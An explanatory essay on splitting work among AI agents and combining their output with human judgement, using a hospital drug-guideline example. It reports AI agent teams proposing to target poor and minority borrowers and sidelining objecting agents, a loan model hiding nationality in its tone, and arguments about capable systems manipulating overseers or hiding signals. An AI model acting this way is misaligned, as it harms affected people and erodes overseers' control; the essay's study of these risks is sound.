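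Designers of practical agents often don't try to make the pieces self-contained. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a long request into an ordered list of bounded subtasks but keeps the original request as the goal each one must serve. This keeps the work from drifting away from the request, but it also removes the protection that comes from a worker not knowing what its work is for.

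### How errors build up, and what voting can fix

A task with many pieces has many places to go wrong. If each of $s$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one error ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P = p^s$$

If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so it fails nearly two times out of three. With a million steps, even a 50% chance of success would require an average of fewer than one error per million steps.

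But small pieces are also cheap to repeat. Suppose several workers answer the same step independently, and answers keep coming in until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

For steps with $p = 0.99$, a small lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | All 100 steps right | All 1,000,000 steps right |
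|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.9999% | 99% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Earlier language models working alone had solved stacks of five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but failed on taller ones. The new system used fresh calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. The system accepted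 an answer once it had a lead of three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often signs that the model had gone wrong. The system made every move correctly.

This result depends on keeping the pieces small. If each worker made 100 moves instead of one, the votes would have to match on all 100. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of moves per piece. With one move per piece, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

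Voting works as long as the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose that on some unusual step the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 23% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the right answer wins 2% of the time. Extra votes make the result worse because the workers share the mistake. In *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of methods that use more computing on each answer, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also note that choosing the most common answer assumes that common answers tend to be correct.

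The million-move run came close to this problem once. Most steps were settled within a few votes, but one took 18 rounds before the right answer won the vote. In the published samples from that step, the model made the same mistake in both wrong answers, taking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Before the researchers filtered out the odd-looking answers, the first two votes were also both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits the result into a general theory of how networks of agents suppress errors, but that theory leaves out debates between models, where a message can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

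Voting can't repair a bad plan either. The strategy in every prompt was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and to make the only other legal move in between. That works for an even number of disks, but with 21 disks it would move the whole stack to the wrong peg. This would happen even if the workers followed their instructions perfectly and voted unanimously on all of the roughly two million moves.

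Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution rather than insight, since they supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step. In a smaller trial, the agents themselves split multiplication problems into simpler ones, voting on each split as well as each answer. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But schoolchildren learn a standard way to break up a multiplication, so this is still far from finding a new way to split an unfamiliar problem.

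### Teams of agents on ordinary work

Puzzles with a known solution make dividing work look easier than it is, so messier work is a useful further test. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and task set, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

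On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63%, against 35% for one agent, a relative gain of 81%. One member could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. A team gave one member the recipe and another the inventory, which everybody could already see, and used up its budget on messages. The researchers scored the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Their explanation is that the financial questions split into parallel parts, while each planning step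 depends on the one before.

The way a team combined its results mattered too. In uncoordinated teams, members worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. These teams did worse than single agents, succeeding on 37% of tasks overall compared with 47%, while teams with a coordinator succeeded on about 46%. Members of uncoordinated teams also lost track of established facts about three times as often as members of teams with a coordinator. The coordinators were AI systems, so we can't tell from this study whether a person would do the job as well.

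Kim and colleagues also report that errors increased by a factor of 17.2 in uncoordinated teams and 4.4 in coordinated ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. On software repair, where single agents averaged 52%, every kind of team did slightly worse. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from six sets of tasks and models that are now about a year old. The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage, since a hospital could choose to spend more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in building web applications, computing per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose again. If the general pattern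 holds, splitting up work will more often make the results worse as single agents improve, and the case for doing it will have to rest on safety.

### What makes a task divisible

These experiments suggest that whether a task can be divided depends less on whether its steps must be done in order than on how much information has to pass between them. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the one before, but the task could be split into a million pieces because three short lists describe the whole position and the next worker needs nothing else. In the relay, workers passed on a ten-page document, and reading it could take up the whole turn. For the hospital, calculating a dose is like the puzzle, since a patient's weight and kidney function fit on one line. Working out why two trials disagree is more like the relay, because the explanation might be anywhere in either report.

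It also helps a great deal if someone already knows how to divide the work. Reviewers of medical evidence have standard forms for extracting trial results, so a hospital can reuse a division that others have tested. There is no such form for deciding whether evidence from healthy 75-year-olds applies to frail patients of 90. A capable model will readily propose subtasks for that question, but Yang and colleagues warn that models may leave out necessary ones. If a subtask is missing, voting on the others won't supply it.

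Each piece also needs an answer that workers usually get right and that someone can check. Otherwise, repeating the work only makes a shared mistake look more certain. Extracting bleeding rates meets this condition, but judging whether a trial is good enough to rely on may not, since several copies of one model could agree for the same bad reason.

The hardest condition to meet is that a worker can tell from the piece alone what matters to the rest of the task. Nothing in the piece of Obama's memoir that the model summarised showed that Laura was a minor figure. Similarly, an AI asked only for trial results has no reason to report which patients the trials excluded. The hospital can add a column for exclusions once somebody thinks of it. It could also tell the AI what the table is for and ask it to report anything relevant, but then the subtask is no longer self-contained.

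## Do safe parts add up to a safe whole?

A hospital could divide the work of writing a guideline into sensible subtasks, get an accurate answer to each, and still publish a guideline that harms patients. Safety therefore requires something besides good parts, and researchers disagree about what. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote a long critique of amplification, a training scheme in which a person combines answers from many AI helpers. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the scheme, replied point by point.

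### Good workers in a Chinese room

Yudkowsky borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room, following a rulebook for arranging Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers, so the system as a whole can hold a conversation that the person inside can't follow. Searle was arguing about whether machines understand anything, but Yudkowsky was interested in control. If the conversation is a restaurant order, the person in the room can't use it to ask for a favourite dish.

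Christiano had described an amplified system in similar terms, as people who each work for a day and pass messages around while nobody has the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A worker's good intentions can only influence things that the worker understands.
2. If the pieces are small enough, no worker understands what the whole system is doing or what will come of it.
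3. The workers' good intentions therefore can't steer the whole system.
4. So a system of well-meaning workers is safe only if something else makes it safe.

Letting the workers depart from the rulebook doesn't help much. They can't tell whether the system is doing good or harm, so they don't know which symbols to change.

Yudkowsky's test case was the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method for training neural networks. He imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic and stop after a day, which is long enough to learn algebra. The only way he could see for them to invent the method was to operate a larger program they didn't understand. That program would do the real thinking, and it might act without regard for what the workers wanted. If it was much cleverer than the workers and searched for outputs they would approve of, he expected it to find ways to manipulate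 them.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. His argument starts from what causes misalignment:

1. A system becomes misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures within it. Having many parts isn't enough.
2. Developers can build weak workers that are free of harmful pressures.
3. People can combine these workers into something more capable without adding any.
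4. By repeating this, they can get a very capable system that is still free of them.

Optimisation pressure comes from any process that tries many options and keeps the ones that score best. The loan model that learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its tone was under this pressure.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. Christiano accepted that aligned workers can together carry out an unaligned search, which would leave him with the problem he started with. They disagreed about whether people can add capability without adding such a search. Christiano thought the answer depended on how far thinking can be divided, and he hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

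Later experiments haven't settled the question. In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, the workers followed a procedure the researchers supplied, so they were in the same position as the person in Searle's Chinese room.

For a hospital, the weakest point in Christiano's argument is that it assumes the workers are free of harmful pressures. A critic objected that even ordinary organisations have trouble with employees whose interests differ from their employers'. Christiano answered that evolution has given people aims of their own, whereas he wanted to build workers without that history. But a hospital can't assume that the model it buys was built this way, because developers often train models with rewards.

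Testing the model's output wouldn't be enough to find out. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Christiano agreed this was hard. Part of his answer was to use an overseer more capable than the worker, with some insight into the worker's internal reasoning, which few hospitals could provide.

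### How much should each worker see?

Christiano also worried about inputs that corrupt whoever reads them, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. In a large system, one corrupted worker could corrupt others. He proposed limiting how much any worker can read.

William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, explained in 2018 what this would sacrifice. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person with between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer can only receive messages from a fixed, finite list. Christiano guessed that a list of $10^8$ possible messages would probably be safe and that one of $10^{30}$ probably wouldn't be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is the difference between a two-word phrase and one of about seven words.

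A short list of possible inputs is safer because people can work out in advance how a worker should respond to each one. Saunders noted that a lookup table could then replace the worker. But people know a lot that they can't put into rules. A translator who sees a whole sentence can use a feel for both languages, which doesn't help when the sentence arrives two words at a time. Christiano thought that low-bandwidth workers could still recognise a picture of a cat by reducing "it has pointy ears" to claims about lines and angles, and eventually about single pixels. But somebody would have to work out that reasoning explicitly, and Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach once he understood this.

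The way people split a question can also introduce a danger, even when each part sounds harmless. Suppose a system has to work out what its user wants it to do, and splits this into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Saunders pointed out that the result is an action optimised for a rough guess at the user's values, and the user might hate that action.

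Small inputs also protect the individual worker better than they protect the system. Hackers can take over a program by running fragments of its own code in an order the programmers never intended. Another critic of Christiano's scheme argued that a malicious input could exploit a system of restricted workers in a similar way. Saunders added that workers who see very little may find it harder to detect such an input.

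The hospital faces a milder version of this trade-off when it decides what the AI jobs may send to each other and to the doctor. It could limit the dose calculation's output to a whole number of milligrams below 1,000. With only 1,000 possible messages, the output can't contain a persuasive argument and has little room for a hidden signal, but it also can't include an explanation of what the number means.

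### Correct answers, wrong dose

Suppose patients currently take 8 mg of the blood thinner twice a day, and the trials support 6 mg twice a day. The calculation job is to return the total daily dose, which is 12 mg. The drafting job is to put the calculated dose into the hospital's standard wording, which ends "twice a day". Under the new guideline, patients would therefore take 12 mg twice a day, which raises their daily total from 16 mg to 24 mg instead of lowering it to 12 mg.

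Each job met its own specification. Running each job several times and taking a vote would give the same two outputs, and a doctor who compared the numbers would be reassured to see 12 in both.

Engineers have long known that a system can fail even when every part does its job. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs, as they unfolded during the descent, produced a signal that the software treated as a sign of landing, so it shut down the engines. The signal was normal for the legs, and the software responded as its specification required. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which some part doesn't do its job.

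Leveson argues more broadly that safety and reliability are different properties. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification under the expected conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it belongs to the whole system because it depends on how the parts interact. More reliable legs or software wouldn't have saved the lander.

Her other main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the schedule each made decisions that were reasonable given what they knew, but they didn't see how the decisions would combine. The ferry is a less clear case than the lander, because the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep.

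### Counting the connections

Any piece of a divided task could clash with any other. With $n$ pieces, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The hospital's four jobs make 6 pairs. Ten jobs would make 45 pairs, and 40 would make 780, about 17 times as many. If each pair took ten minutes to check, a doctor could check the connections between ten jobs in a working day, but 40 jobs would take 130 hours.

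The pieces in most of those pairs probably don't affect each other, but someone has to confirm that. Checking pairs also misses problems that arise only when three pieces combine. For example, old age, weak kidneys and a second drug might each raise the level of the blood thinner slightly, so that any two are tolerable together but all three are dangerous.

Adding a safety check also creates new connections. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

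They argue for designing systems with fewer connections. They think air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors that barely interact, with strict rules for handing over a plane and enough distance between planes to correct a mistake. If the hospital put its 40 pieces into four groups of ten, and each group exchanged only an agreed summary with the others, there would be 180 pairs within the groups and 6 between them, for a total of 186 instead of 780. But that count holds only if the groups are independent in every other way, and medicine doesn't divide up as neatly as airspace. Kidney function affects the dose, the drug interactions and the risk of bleeding, whichever group deals with it.

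Even a crude rule about how the parts connect can help. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents with different users share things like a group food order. Blocking the agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them without the rule.

Mathematics is the best case for assembling a whole from separately checked parts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents later produced a shorter version in 28.7 hours. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, including whether later theorems use each earlier one correctly. If one agent proved a result for even numbers and another applied it to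 all numbers, a mistake much like confusing a daily dose with a single dose, Lean would reject the step.

A hospital could borrow part of this by requiring a unit on every number, so that a simple program can reject "mg per day" where the draft needs "mg per dose". But nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a guideline safe. Lean checked the agents' proof but didn't make the agents safe, and Anthropic still cut them off from the internet, screened each command before it ran and monitored everything the team did.

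### Requirements that belong to no single piece

Some requirements apply to the whole task rather than to a connection between two pieces. Leveson distinguishes a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry it out. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison its neighbours. Someone dividing the mission into subtasks can easily leave out the constraints, because they don't obviously belong to any one subtask.

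In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in teams of AI agents. They compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten required a business proposal and were based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. Another required a program to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views, and the last required a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

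In one of the business tasks, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and its data showed that poorer customers and some minority communities brought in the most revenue through fees and refinancing. In the published examples, a single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans, while a team suggested looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and added paperwork to help defend the practice.

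With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but scored lower on ethics. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without being told which system wrote them. They gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap that the AI grader found.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering those concerns. Other agents ignored the objectors and then stopped emailing them. This explanation is plausible, but the teams differed from the single agents in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of splitting the work from the effects of roles and communication.

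They then repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics score fell below that of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the software tasks, the ethics score was based on the share of false stories recommended or sepsis cases missed.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
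| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

On two kinds of task, a better model nearly removed the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task it raised both scores equally, so the gap stayed the same. Two OpenAI models mostly didn't show the gap, though one, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. It seems teams of well-behaved agents can behave well, but a hospital can't infer this from tests of one agent.

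People with bad intentions can exploit the same weakness, because requests that each look harmless can together serve a harmful purpose.

### What a person adds

In the business tasks, an AI wrote the final proposal. If a doctor writes the final guideline instead, someone sees the whole, which answers the strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument. The doctor can ask whether the guideline would harm frail patients, even if none of the subtasks mentioned them.

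The doctor can also depart from the plan. Leveson notes that operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances. They have caused accidents that way too, but a spreadsheet that combines results by a fixed rule can't use judgement.

This protection extends only as far as the doctor's understanding. If the case for the lower dose rests on a statistical adjustment the doctor can't follow, the doctor is no better placed on that part of the decision than the person in Searle's room. The captain of the *Herald* was in charge of the whole ship, but he couldn't see the bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he had to assume that somebody had closed them.

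A doctor who receives only finished outputs has a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that whoever delegates a task knows less about it than the agent doing it, which has its own context and reasoning and may report selectively. Having the AI workers discuss their findings first may not solve this. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) describes tests in which each agent held different pieces of the information needed for a decision. With all six models, the groups were less accurate than a single agent.

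This is a reason to send each result straight to the doctor instead of having an AI merge them first. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, objections could disappear before the final proposal, so a person who read only the proposal might never learn of them. If the results arrive separately, the doctor at least sees any warning a worker includes.

But more reading also exposes the doctor to more influence, the same trade-off Saunders described for low-bandwidth workers. A doctor who sees only the numbers will probably miss the confusion between 12 mg a day and 12 mg a dose. Reading the full reports gives the doctor a chance of catching it, but a fluent argument for the wrong dose could also persuade the doctor.

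## How well do people combine AI output with their own judgement?

A doctor who combines AI results has to keep the right ones and reject the wrong ones, usually without knowing which are which. Researchers have tested people on this for years, mostly with simpler jobs than writing a guideline. In a typical experiment, a person looks at a case, such as a hotel review that may be fake, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. The researchers compare how well the person does alone, the AI does alone and the two do together.

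### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, which gave them 370 comparisons. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

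By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

On average, people with AI did much better than people without it ($g = 0.64$). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval $-0.39$ to $-0.07$).

The result depends heavily on who was stronger and somewhat on the kind of task:

| Comparisons | Number | $g$ against the better of the two |
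|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Choosing an option or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | 34 | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from few comparisons and could be zero, although it does differ reliably from the loss on decisions.

One of the pooled studies shows how much the relative strength of people and AI matters, because it kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across tasks. When classifying photos of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, a doctor adds most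 when the AI is the weaker of the two, which will be true of fewer tasks as models improve. Across the pooled studies, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference on average.

Most of these experiments tested something closer to reviewing AI output than to integrating it. In the three that gave the person and the AI each a fixed subtask, the average effect was $g = 0.22$, but the confidence interval runs from $-0.42$ to $0.87$, so the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain.

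None of the three had a person combine separate AI results. In the first, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI produced the final assessment. That assessment was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the second, an AI classified the images on which it predicted it would be more reliable than a person and left the rest to people, so nobody had to combine AI output with their own judgement. Accuracy rose to 84%, from 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

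The third was the only one of the three in which a person finished the AI's work. The AI summarised a post and the person edited the summary. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, against 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves. The meta-analysis therefore gives reason for caution about having people check AI answers, but it barely tests the proposal.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, took a more hopeful view of the same data. They found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether people's answers were right, which leaves little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. The average in those conditions was $g = 0.12$, compared with $-0.17$ in the rest. The gap was wider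 when the AI also gave explanations, at $0.30$ with feedback and $-0.31$ without. Explanations may simply persuade people until they find out how often the AI is wrong.

This evidence is tentative. Of those four averages, only the $-0.31$ is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A hospital that changes a dose may wait years to see the effect on strokes, and even then may be unable to tell whether the AI's table or the doctor's reading of it caused a bad result.

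### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when experts receive AI advice. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that estimated the probability of each medical condition from the X-ray alone. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

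The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions and they took slightly longer over each case. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, cut their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with predictions when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when the AI was uncertain. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but those who had been confident that a condition was absent did worse.

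Agarwal and colleagues explained this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In terms of odds (a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1), it says roughly that

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The ideal radiologist has $b = d = 1$ and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to their own reading. The actual radiologists had a $b$ of about 0.26 and a $d$ of about 0.88, so they gave the AI much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 50% and the AI supplies new evidence that favours pneumonia by 9 to 1. The ideal radiologist would raise the estimate to 90%, but one with a $b$ of 0.26 would raise it only to 64%.

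Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but by itself it does no harm, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. The harm came because the radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises their estimate. The AI then gives 30%, mainly because of the same shadow. If 30% is higher than the usual rate of the condition, the radiologist takes it as further evidence and raises the estimate again, when a prediction that modest should have lowered it. This matches the data, in which radiologists' estimates rose on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, whereas the ideal radiologist's would have fallen.

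The theory also predicts which readings the AI should improve for someone who ignores the overlap. In the quarter of readings where the theory predicted a clear improvement, the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the other three quarters it rose by 0.03 to 0.04, which cancelled the gain.

So the same doctors can rely on an AI too little in general and still let it mislead them on particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They leave open whether this holds for generative AI, and the experiment provides little evidence about practice over months or years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs of real patients. It also found that radiologists actively judged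 the AI's output rather than passively accepting or rejecting it, and that their patterns of agreement with it changed over time.

### When the same cases fool both

Overlap between a person's errors and the AI's also limits how many of the AI's errors the person could catch. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and an AI 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on $0.2 \times 0.1 = 2\%$ of cases, so the person is right on 8% of cases where the AI is wrong. But if some cases are hard for everybody, both might be wrong on 8%, and the person could then correct the AI on only 2%.

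| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the person right | 8% | 2% |
| Only the AI right | 18% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Chance that an answer is right when they agree | 97% | 91% |
| Accuracy if every disagreement ends well | 98% | 92% |

When the person's and the AI's errors overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, even though neither has become less accurate. A shared answer is wrong about 1 time in 11, compared with about 1 in 37 when their errors are independent. The person gives the right answer on 20% of the AI's errors instead of 80%, and this share is the highest possible correction rate.

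Even those ceilings assume that the person always knows who is right. In practice, a person who overrules the AI will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let $c$ be how often the person overrules the AI when only the person is right, and $w$ how often they do so when only the AI is right. With independent errors, the accuracy of the pair is

$$0.90 + 0.08c - 0.18w$$

and with overlapping errors it is

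$$0.90 + 0.02c - 0.12w$$

Someone with fairly good judgement might overrule the AI 60% of the time when they should and 20% of the time when they shouldn't. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the pair reaches 91.2% accuracy, slightly better than the AI alone. If their errors overlap, the pair reaches only 88.8%, worse than the AI alone. To match the AI alone in the second case, the person would have to be six times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

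*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people treat AI recommendations as independent of their own information, even when both rest on shared evidence. In the model, the amount of overlap helps determine whether the AI improves or impairs their decisions.

In the hospital, the doctor's and the AI's errors are likely to overlap whenever they read the same thing. If a trial's abstract makes the lower dose sound safer than the trial's tables do, it could mislead both of them, and the doctor might then mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary of the trial has no independent evidence to check it against, and so will accept any plausible error in it.

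### Fact-checking with a language model

The radiologists' AI could only read X-rays. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a similar test, run in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading language model. The researchers paid members of the US public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw the AI's probability that each statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI couldn't.

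In the first stage, 1,501 people who saw the AI's probabilities judged 73.5% of the statements correctly. If they had just followed the AI, they would have got 73.3%. How people compared with the AI depended heavily on how sure it was. When it gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was fairly sure, they would have done better to follow it.

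The second stage compared several ways of sharing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Both people and the AI contributed to the best results, but almost all of the benefit came from assigning each case to whichever was better suited to it. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases assigned to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

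People didn't always follow the AI when it was sure, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The radiologists' problem seemed to be more that they gave the AI's evidence too little weight. A hospital would need to know which problem its doctors have, since telling them that the AI is accurate won't help much if they already believe that but trust themselves more.

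Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its confidence was 50%. That is a sensible use of time if the AI's confidence is reliable, as it was here by design. But if an AI is confidently wrong, people will pay the least attention to its mistakes.

GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models of mid-2026, by combining its probabilities with what they had learned about how people respond. The best arrangement would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This projection covers one kind of task and involved no new participants, but it suggests that the room for human correction is shrinking quickly on questions an AI can answer from general knowledge.

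### How a draft can narrow the search

The radiologists and fact-checkers were answering questions they had been given. A person who puts the results together also has to notice what nobody asked, and reading an AI's work first may make this harder. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of how this might happen to safety engineers, whose job includes listing the ways a machine could hurt people.

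Siddique's main example is a robot that looks after older people at home. An AI that has learned from general writing about robots might list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out what happens when someone with dementia doesn't react to a warning signal. Even if every hazard on the list is real, an engineer who starts from it will mostly think about collisions and mechanical failures. The competence shadow is this narrowing of what the engineer considers.

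Siddique describes four causes. First, the draft sets the categories the engineer thinks in. Second, checking its entries takes time away from looking for new ones, and checking is more comfortable because it has a clear end. Third, an engineer who thinks of something new may doubt it and drop it because the AI left it out. Fourth, managers who see a draft appear within minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

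In the theory, these effects multiply. If the AI finds a share $q_{AI}$ of all the hazards, and the engineer would find a share $q_h$ alone, then together they are expected to find

$$Q = q_{AI} + (1 - q_{AI}) \cdot f \cdot a \cdot r \cdot t \cdot q_h$$

where $f$, $a$, $r$ and $t$ are what remains of the engineer's ability after each of the four effects. Suppose the AI finds 65% of the hazards and the engineer alone would find 85%. With Siddique's values for the four effects,

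$$Q = 0.65 + 0.35 \times (0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6) \times 0.85 \approx 0.68$$

An engineer who reviews the AI's draft finds 68% of the hazards, fewer than they would find without AI. If the draft did not affect the engineer's own search, the engineer and the AI would together find 95%.

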